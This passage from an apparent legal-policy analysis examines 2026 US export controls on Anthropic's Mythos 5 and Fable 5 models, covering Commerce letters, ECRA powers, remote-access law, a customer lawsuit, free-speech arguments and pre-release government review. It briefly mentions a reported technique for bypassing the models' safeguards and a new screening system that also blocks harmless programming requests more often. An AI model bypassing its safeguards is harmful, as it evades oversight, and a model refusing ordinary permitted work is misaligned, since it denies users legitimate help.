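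| Anthropic engineer in California on a work visa | Both | Fable 5 | Neither |
| Foreign employee of a US power company on the list | Both | Fable 5 | Neither |
| Bank in Tokyo | Both | Both | Neither |

The middle column shows that for four days, oddly, Anthropic's foreign engineers could work without a license on Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, but not on Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. The June 26 letter makes more sense as a way to get Mythos 5 back to organizations that defend important systems. Because Lutnick cleared whole organizations, including their foreign staff, Anthropic also didn't have to check each user's nationality.

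The government continued to influence who could use Mythos 5 after the license requirement ended. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on extending access to its other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

### What Anthropic promised

According to Spencer Fane, the June 30 letter identifies three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
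- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic announced more detailed promises of its own the same day. It said it would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before broad release. It would also tell the government promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse. It offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work toward a voluntary industry-wide security standard. The company described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not say whether the government had made any of them a condition for lifting the controls.

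By then Anthropic had also trained a new screening system, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The new system also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the first letter.

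The exact terms of the three commitments remained secret. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", but Spencer Fane found no criteria for that decision in the letter, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Without these details, Anthropic's customers cannot judge whether it is close to breaking a commitment, and its competitors cannot use the settlement to predict what the government would expect from them.

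### Questions from Congress

On June 18, while both models were still offline, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and asked him to reply by June 26. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Liccardo's office, contains the full letter.

The lawmakers asked Lutnick to identify every legal authority behind the order and to say whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe the law on emerging technologies requires. They asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, who carried out the technical evaluations, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked when officials first contacted Anthropic, and whether the company had seen the evidence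 and had a chance to fix the problem before the order.

Four of the questions were about the criteria for rescinding the order, restoring public access and granting a license, and about who in the administration would decide. The last question was whether other developers had received similar letters or should expect them.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered some questions about the order on July 14 at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his budget. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, covers penalties, staffing and tariffs and does not mention Anthropic, but committee members raised the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications, but Kessler said that BIS does not need their formal approval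 to send an is-informed letter.

That reply concerned is-informed letters in general and did not settle the lawmakers' question about emerging technologies, which was about a separate process set out in ECRA. The reply also means BIS could impose the restriction without formal sign-off from the departments that would normally have reviewed any license application Anthropic made under it.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's contact with the White House, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny. He said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and named CAISI. His answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, although CAISI could have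 thought the safeguards strong and still considered the underlying model too dangerous to spread.

Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, and Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But he thought the government would write public, industry-wide rules for evaluating advanced models, as Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

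Until then, Kessler pointed to the voluntary pre-release review that President Trump set up by executive order on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not.

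## Legal powers over a model that is on no control list

The tools that Kessler mentioned do not depend on the control list. Lutnick relied on two of them in June, and BIS has others that would let it restrict a model that appears in no published rule. Most of these tools raise two disputed questions: whether a trained model is "technology" in the legal sense, and whether letting someone use it over the internet is an export. No court appears to have answered either question.

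### Interim controls on emerging technology

The power that Commerce had reportedly never used before comes from section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of ECRA. Under this section, the President leads a process in which the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology and whether controls would work, and must let the public comment. The commerce secretary then controls the technologies they identify, and can use interim controls to do so, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

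Those words describe a letter to a single company almost exactly, and they are the government's best textual argument. An interim control is useful only if it comes before the final one, so Congress must have expected the secretary to act before a regulation was ready. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which means technology that has been through the process. On a natural reading, the secretary can act before the regulation is issued but not before the technology is identified, and Kessler told Congress that the June order had gone through no interagency review. The government could cite a November 2018 notice in which BIS named artificial intelligence as one of fourteen fields that might contain emerging technologies, but that notice asked for comments on a whole field and did not identify a particular kind of model as essential to national security.

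In June there was another obstacle to using section 4817, which does not cover technology already on the control list for certain reasons, including regional stability. BIS had listed model weights under its regional stability rules, and the entry was still in the regulations, though unenforced. The weights of a closed model above the threshold were therefore arguably ineligible for an emerging-technology control. BIS removed the entry in November, which made section 4817 easier to use against the next model.

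When choosing how strict a control should be, the secretary must also consider which countries the United States already restricts and who is likely to use the technology. The June order treated a Canadian hospital and a Chinese intelligence bureau alike, so it is hard to see what weight Lutnick gave either factor.

The secretary may not use section 4817 on anything that section 1702(b) protects. That provision of US sanctions law exempts "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. The Treasury Department, which administers sanctions, has long read the exemption as covering only material that already exists. On that reading, the exemption would not cover an answer that a model writes on request, though it might cover the weights.

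### Letters about military intelligence and weapons

Lutnick's other ground was the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which needs no interagency process. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use it only for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", and only if the risk of diversion involves a country the rule covers. These countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those that the United States embargoes or lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and Cuba.

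A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use means developing, making, operating or maintaining weapons and other military items in support of such an organization. Searching commercial software for flaws might not qualify, even if the GRU did it. But either a use or a user is enough, so BIS needs to find only a risk that the GRU would get the model. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding a factual basis.

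The word "specific" is harder to reconcile with an order that covered every foreign person. The best-known earlier letter of comparable breadth went to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022, when the government required licenses to send two of its most advanced chips to any customer in China or Russia. That letter specified the items and the countries but not the buyers. The government can argue that naming two models is specific enough, and that a model is easier to divert than a chip because a GRU officer can open an account through a front company in London. But a front company could buy almost anything sold online, and if that risk always justified a worldwide requirement, the rule's list of countries would have little purpose.

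The regulations contain similar rules for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and BIS can send letters under those too. The rule on chemical and biological weapons applies to their development or use anywhere in the world. If the government were concerned that a model could help someone make a pathogen, this rule would support a worldwide order much better than the military-intelligence rule supported the one against Anthropic.

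BIS can also regulate what Americans do, without showing that they exported anything. Congress authorized controls on Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services, and BIS implemented them in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Under section 744.6, an American company needs a license for any service it knows may assist a military-intelligence user in the named countries, and BIS can notify a company that a particular activity carries this risk. Answering the GRU's requests through an API is plausibly a service, whatever the legal status of the model. This looks like the government's strongest legal basis for restricting remote access, but it covers only help to particular kinds of users, so it could not easily justify cutting off a bank in Tokyo. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*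 (2024), BIS proposed extending these controls to ordinary military users and other intelligence agencies.

### The temporary 0Y521 class

The 0Y521 class is slower to use than a letter but legally tidier. BIS can put an item in the class, with the agreement of the State and Defense departments, if the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy justifies control. The listing is public and lasts for a year, with limited extensions. If BIS has not moved the item to a permanent entry before the listing expires, the item goes back to EAR99.

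In January 2020, BIS used the class to control software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images, and required a license for every destination except Canada. It listed this as software rather than technology, a precedent it could follow with an AI model. But a public listing would apply to every developer whose product met the description, so BIS would first have to write a description that other companies could check their models against.

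### Whether a trained model is technology

The importance of the two disputed questions varies from one power to another.

| Power | Must the model be "technology"? | Must there be an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim control under section 4817 | Yes | Yes |
| Letter about military intelligence or weapons | No, software also counts | Yes |
| 0Y521 listing | No, software also counts | Yes |
| Control on Americans' services under section 744.6 | No | No |

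For foreign users inside the United States, though, software alone is not enough, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code.

In the U.S. Code, "technology" includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", and the general definition in the EAR also uses "necessary". Mayer Brown contrasts the statute with the EAR's use of "required", but that is a separate defined term in many control list entries. It covers only the part of a technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that BIS wants to control. Information can therefore be necessary for using an item without being "required".

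Either way, the information has to be for some item, and Lutnick did not name one. The simplest candidate is the AI system itself. The program that runs a model is software, so it is an item, and it cannot produce an answer without the weights. The weights are then information necessary for the use of an item, and the statutory definition does not require that item to be on the control list. Congress also wrote that technology "includes" such information, so the term can cover more than that, and BIS put weights in a technology entry in 2025. Rozenshtein criticizes the order for its lack of standards but still considers weights the best fit for export control law, describing them as "the actual technology item itself".

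This argument is reasonable, but it would also make map data a technology for using a navigation app, since the app can't work without it. Few people would call the map that. The definition makes most sense for know-how, such as a manual that shows factory workers how to make a turbine blade.

Existing controls on hacking tools are another possible legal basis. The control list already covers software for delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and technology for developing it. A model that can write a working exploit might count as information necessary to develop such a program. However, weaker models did as well as Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests, and it is difficult to call one model necessary, let alone peculiarly responsible, for something that competing models can also do. The government would have to rely on abilities that only Mythos 5 had, and it has published no evidence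 of what those were.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower version, in which the technology is the individual answer rather than the model. A user in Minsk who asks for an exploit and gets one has received specific information for developing a hacking tool. This avoids much of the difficulty over weights, but Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted two named models and did not mention outputs. Most answers are harmless. On this theory, BIS could demand that Anthropic stop giving exploit code to foreign users, but it could justify withdrawing a whole model only if the safeguards were too weak to block such answers. Officials were saying roughly that in public, but the letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

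If a court decided that weights were not technology, the government could no longer use section 4817 or control foreign staff's access to weights in the United States. It could still argue that a model file is software and that the military-intelligence rule requires a license to send it abroad, so a developer that won this argument might still need a license for some exports.

### Whether remote access is an export

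ECRA defines an export in much the same way as the EAR. When a customer in Japan uses a model through an API, text is sent across the Pacific in both directions, but the model stays on its server.

BIS considered similar arrangements in its three advisory opinions. In 2009, it concluded that a company selling computing capacity over the internet was providing a service, which the EAR do not cover. The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign nationals who maintain a cloud provider's systems, and the 2014 opinion with customers abroad who use software on American servers without downloading it. An advisory opinion answers one company's question and does not stop BIS from changing its position. But Mayer Brown notes that BIS left these three on its website and that cloud companies have relied on them widely.

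BIS took a similar position in a 2016 rule on what counts as a release. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because neither reveals the underlying technology. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 does not see its weights, source code or design.

The government's most promising reply is that distillation could give a foreign laboratory much of a model's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. The government could add that Congress told the President to prevent unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons and to apply controls regardless of the kind of transaction. It could then argue that providing a model through an API is one way of transferring the technology.

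Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code. A skilled programmer can work backward from object code to something like the original source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export of the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer a release of the model. The distillation argument could support a limit on accounts that send millions of systematic questions, but a lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract is not extracting the model.

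The June letter's reading therefore looks weaker than the claim that weights are technology. The lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, argue that rules designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" are a poor fit for models that produce new answers on demand.

The President could also use sanctions law, which covers transactions as well as exports. The Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia. But the exemption for informational materials also applies to sanctions, and Harvard Law Review points out that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

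### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle much of this dispute by adding remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, the House version covers a foreign person's access to a US-controlled item over a network from a different location, if the access poses a serious risk to national security. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons had introduced a Senate version in December 2025.

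The House bill reached the Senate on January 13, 2026, and went to the Banking Committee, the last action listed in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Mayer Brown still described the bill as pending at the end of June. It will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill is some evidence against the June order. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), McCormick's office explained that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access", and most of the House evidently thought the extra power worth voting for. The government can reply that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt, and that what legislators believed in 2026 does not determine what a 2018 act means. Courts tend to take that reply seriously. The November 2026 rule on access to chips may be stronger evidence. BIS could have declared that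 renting a chip over the internet is an export, but instead it licensed the chips themselves and attached conditions about who would use them. This suggests that BIS was somewhat cautious about the broader theory, although hardware controls are also easier to enforce.

Even if the bill passed, it would cover only access to items under US control, so the argument about whether and how a model is an item would remain.

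### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the June order in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. The San Jose company, whose software drafts and manages legal cases, had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its platform. Its developers work from Canada, so it would have lost much of its access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans. Anthropic did not join the case.

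The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no control list classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that the models and their outputs are protected informational materials. Legion is right about classification, but this does not help it much, since a letter under section 744.22(b) can cover items that are on no list.

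Legion anticipated the government's likely defense that Anthropic caused Legion's loss by cutting off American customers when the order never required it to. In the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion answers that Anthropic "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences".

The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately comment on the suit, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Federal court rules normally give the government 60 days to answer a complaint, but Lutnick withdrew the order after seven days. No news outlet appears to have reported a government answer or a ruling.

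Withdrawing the order did not automatically end the case, but it gave the government a good reason to ask for dismissal. A court generally will not rule on an order that no longer exists, but it can if the government withdrew the order voluntarily and might reissue it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to restore the license requirement, which helps Legion. The government could answer that Legion has its access back and that a new order would probably concern a different model and different facts.

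### How far courts can review an order

Even a live case would face an unusual barrier, because Congress exempted almost everything done under ECRA from two parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Those parts require most federal agencies to give public notice of new rules, and let courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's authority. The exemption is in section 4821 of the U.S. Code, and its main exception concerns the procedure for civil penalties. According to the National Academies, the export law of 1979 had already removed Commerce's decisions from this kind of review.

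A company therefore can't get an order overturned under that act by showing that the technical evidence was thin, or that officials singled out one developer without a good explanation. In an ordinary case, these would be two of the strongest complaints about the June order. ECRA includes policies such as keeping export controls "transparent, predictable, and timely", but courts have no ordinary means of enforcing them. Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold export decisions.

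Constitutional claims remain possible, as does a claim that an official acted wholly outside the law. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the second kind of claim to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. The exemption for informational materials is important because it is one of the few such prohibitions available, but it limits only controls under section 4817. If the government defended the order under the military-intelligence rule alone, Legion would have to find another prohibition.

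The Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies may not help a challenger, because the Court based it on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act from which ECRA exempts actions taken under it. A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that this doctrine calls for new legislation before the government restricts AI development. The government would reply that export control is a traditional national security function, where Congress delegates broadly on purpose.

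A company's remaining option is to ignore the order and argue in its defense that no export took place. A court would then have to decide what "export" means. But a willful violation carries criminal penalties of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, so few companies would test the question this way.

### The free speech argument

The First Amendment matters more than usual here because section 4821 cannot remove its protections. The most relevant precedents come from the 1990s, when the government used export controls to restrict encryption software.

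Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. As Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or an academic paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed 2–1 that the source code was speech. It found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that speakers had to get official permission first. It also found that the system gave officials too much discretion, without firm time limits or proper review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

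*Junger v. Daley* (2000) arose because Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in controlling it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. *Junger* is the firmer precedent on whether code is speech, but the stronger attack on licensing comes from an opinion that is no longer binding.

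Both courts relied on the fact that people read and write source code. Nobody reads weights, and Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The Ninth Circuit panel was careful not to extend its ruling to all software. If courts saw weights as a machine part stored as numbers, the encryption cases would be of little help.

A model's answers are a more natural candidate for First Amendment protection, because they are words that people read. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. In his view, a developer makes similar choices when it selects training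 data and sets guardrails. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech".

Salib (2024) disagrees, arguing that nobody is speaking when a model answers. A developer builds a model to say almost anything, including things that neither the developer nor the user has thought or believes, so its answers don't communicate any person's ideas. Salib accepts that weaker protection may apply when the government burdens speech indirectly. *Moody* also gives this side some support. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds that nearly every justice expressed doubt about whether using AI tools is protected speech, at least in that setting.

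Bartholdi's better argument seems to be the right to receive information, because it does not require the model to be a speaker. It also suits a company like Legion, since an American business that wants a model's answers has First Amendment rights, while foreigners abroad generally do not. The government would reply that the order left Americans free to use both models and targeted dangerous capabilities rather than ideas.

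The government would also rely on the TikTok case. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used a fairly lenient test and deferred to the government's judgment about national security. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for AI regulation. The decision is less helpful for an order like Lutnick's, because Congress had debated the TikTok law and put its reasons on the public record, whereas Anthropic received a private letter with little explanation.

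Two articles from fall 2026 discuss how the government could regulate weights despite these doubts. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the government little legal room to regulate open-weight models. The free speech claim is probably strongest for these models, since a developer that publishes weights is trying to communicate with the public, while one that sells API access is mainly providing a service. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections.

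In licensing cases, courts have usually understood those protections to mean clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI could survive as an administrative form of prior restraint. The June order would have had trouble providing those protections because Lutnick gave no criteria for granting a license and set no end date, and Congress had already closed off ordinary judicial review. If a court held that a model's weights or answers were speech, these procedural gaps would probably be easier to challenge than the government's claim that the models were dangerous.

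## How permission is sought and decided

A developer that does not want to challenge a control in court has to ask for permission, and the US government has two ways of deciding. The older is the export license, which BIS grants or refuses under a published procedure with deadlines, written reasons and an appeal. The newer is a pre-release review, which dates from June 2026, when President Trump invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The review is formally voluntary, and the government keeps its terms secret. Few developers need a license for an ordinary shipment because weights are currently on no control list, but every developer of a leading closed model has to consider the pre-release review.

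### Questions a company can ask first

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 748* covers two kinds of request a company can make before it applies for a license. In a classification request, the company asks which Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) an item belongs to. In a request for an advisory opinion, it asks how the rules apply to its situation, such as whether a planned transaction needs a license. *Part 750* gives BIS 14 calendar days to answer a classification request and 30 to answer a request for an advisory opinion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a classification request can cover at most six items, and a favorable advisory opinion does not bind BIS to issue a license later.

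A developer would currently learn very little from a classification, because the likely answer is EAR99. Part 750 suggests that BIS will also tell the developer whether its item is subject to the EAR, but nobody can rely on a classification to establish that.

An advisory opinion could be much more useful. The three that BIS issued on cloud computing between 2009 and 2014 are still the best evidence that remote access is not an export, and a new one on API access to an advanced model would show whether BIS still holds that view. But BIS might answer that API access is an export, and the company that asked could then hardly claim that it found the law unclear. This risk may be one reason for a developer to let someone else ask.

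### The 90-day procedure

A license application describes the item, its intended use and everyone involved, and the applicant can attach letters of explanation. The review period starts when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. If BIS cannot obtain important missing information, it returns the application without action and treats a corrected version as a new application.

BIS can decide a case alone, but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State have the right to review any application. (The regulation also gives this right to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the government abolished in 1999.) The table shows the longest path an application can take if these departments disagree at every stage.

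| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee, an interagency group, decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may object | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may object | 5 | 74 |
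| The Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the commerce secretary, votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The government must either decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the regulation sets no deadline for the President. Few cases should get that far, because a Senate-confirmed official has to sign the first written appeal and the head of the department has to sign any later ones. A department that wants a denial must also give its reasons and cite a statute and a regulation in support within 30 days, or BIS treats it as having no objection.

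An application can take much longer than 90 days because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or considers conditions that BIS has proposed. It can also stop while US officials check the recipient abroad, seek assurances from the recipient's government or consult other governments under an agreement that requires it. An application to send weights to a foreign data center could easily involve several of these delays.

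If BIS intends to refuse, it must notify the applicant in writing within five days of deciding. The notice must give the legal basis, name an official who can discuss the case and describe any changes that would make BIS reconsider. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. The appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS, not to a court.

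A developer could wait 140 days before it can appeal a denial: 90 for the decision, five for the notice and 45 for the denial to become final. Lutnick withdrew the last of the June controls 18 days after imposing them. If Anthropic had applied for a license on the first day, the departments could still have been reviewing its application when he withdrew the requirement.

In fiscal year 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 38,000 export license applications in an average of 38 days each and denied about 2 percent, according to figures that Reuters published in August 2025. Reuters also reported that thousands of applications had since stalled because of turmoil at the agency. The denial rate somewhat understates how often applicants fail to get a license, because it excludes applications that BIS returns without action. These figures cover all kinds of goods and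 destinations, so they are a weak guide to how BIS would treat the weights of an advanced model. BIS has never published a decision on an application to export such weights, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets it keep the details of applications confidential.

An approved license covers only the items, uses and parties that the applicant described. BIS may add conditions, which the applicant must explain to the other parties. A license for technology also lets the recipient share the technology with its permanent foreign employees at the approved site, unless a condition forbids it. A false or misleading statement in the application makes the license void from the start, and BIS can revoke any license without notice.

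### What an application for weights would have to show

Suppose BIS has told a developer by letter that it needs a license to install its newest closed model in a hospital group's data center in São Paulo. The reviewers would want to know who the hospital group is, whether it can keep the weights safe, whether it might pass them on, and how someone could misuse the model.

Officials have long experience assessing the parties to an export, and this assessment does not depend on whether the item is an AI model. BIS considers how reliable each party is and any intelligence about them, and it can ask US officials in Brazil to visit the hospital group. If the group or the Brazilian government prevents the visit, BIS takes that into account.

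Security is harder to document. For some exports of powerful computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a security plan signed by the end user, and for advanced AI chips it has asked applicants for purchase orders. It has no equivalent list of documents for weights. The closest equivalent was the security conditions in the 2025 rule. A developer could still offer to meet them, which would probably be the best evidence available. But BIS dropped the rule before the security deadline, so nobody knows how well the conditions would have worked, and reviewers don't have to accept them.

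The hospital group can promise not to pass the weights on, and BIS can make that a condition of the license, but compliance is harder to check than it is for chips. An inspector who visits a data center to look for 500 licensed chips can count them, and a missing chip is a sign of diversion. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so finding the weights on the right server doesn't show whether there are copies elsewhere. Access logs help if the recipient keeps them honestly. Fine-tuning adds further uncertainty, because a license covers the item described in the application, and BIS has not explained how much a customer can change a model before it becomes a different item.

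The reviewers are least prepared to judge the model's capabilities. BIS's only published measure of them was the compute threshold, which it removed in November. The regulation names four interagency groups that give expert advice on applications. They cover missiles, nuclear items, chemical and biological weapons, and remote sensing spacecraft, but not AI or hacking. If BIS had sent its letter because the model might help someone make a pathogen, the chemical and biological weapons group could at least assess the biology. If the worry was hacking, Defense could ask its National Security Agency (NSA), which is in charge of a classified test of models' hacking abilities. State and Energy have no published method of their own and would have to rely on someone else's result.

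The reviewers would also have to choose which version of the model to test. The results that matter are those for the model without its safeguards, because the hospital group would hold the weights and anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. The developer would naturally send results for the model with its safeguards on, but should have both sets when preparing an application.

### Showing a model to the government before release

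The classified hacking test comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the test and design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA director decides, based only on hacking ability, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not define the term.

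Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power companies, and can work with the officials to choose those partners. The public release may come later, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases.

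The order doesn't provide for a decision at the end of the 30 days. Officials don't have to finish their tests, write a report or tell the developer that it may go ahead. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the two sides might disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it, and that nobody knows what would happen if they still disagreed when the time ran out. Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, because he thought it would stifle innovation.

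The government may also lack the staff for this work. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The order provides no new funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers who take part may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, and that a government store of such details could attract attackers.

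The Commerce Department is only consulted here, through its standards institute, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency that can stop a model with an export order. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the NSA and still receive a letter from Commerce imposing such an order.

Officials finished the framework in early August and presented it to executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on August 4, but decided not to publish it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that the secrecy was defended on national security grounds and because the document is still changing. Some executives reportedly felt they had learned little about how the process would work. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw none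 for hiding "how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the document.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether a developer that takes part can still share its model with foreign governments.

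The framework covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, according to a leaked detail reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. This leaves out open-weight models, though officials told the August meeting that they might add them later. Tech Brew suggests that open-weight models may have been left out because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, which makes reviewing them fairly pointless, and because the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with China's.

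The second explanation seems more convincing. Officials could still test what an open model can do, and they would have more reason to do so before release. Currently, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights, the one form of release the government can't undo.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through something like this process before the framework existed. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. Officials asked it to start smaller, and OpenAI announced "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and said it had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to release the model generally as fast as it could.

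On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". The delay had lasted 12 days. No law required OpenAI to wait, and no published document described what the government was checking or what would satisfy it. OpenAI presented the preview as a response to a request and didn't say what would have happened if it had refused.

### Whether this is a license in all but name

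The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, makes the critics' case most fully. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. In his view, the order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer, so we can learn little from OpenAI's agreement about whether it felt free to refuse.

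Conner is particularly worried about secret favoritism. The administration could name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, as a trusted partner before an election, or delay one company's model while letting a rival's through. He gives no evidence that it has done either. He objects mainly to the lack of rules, and accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

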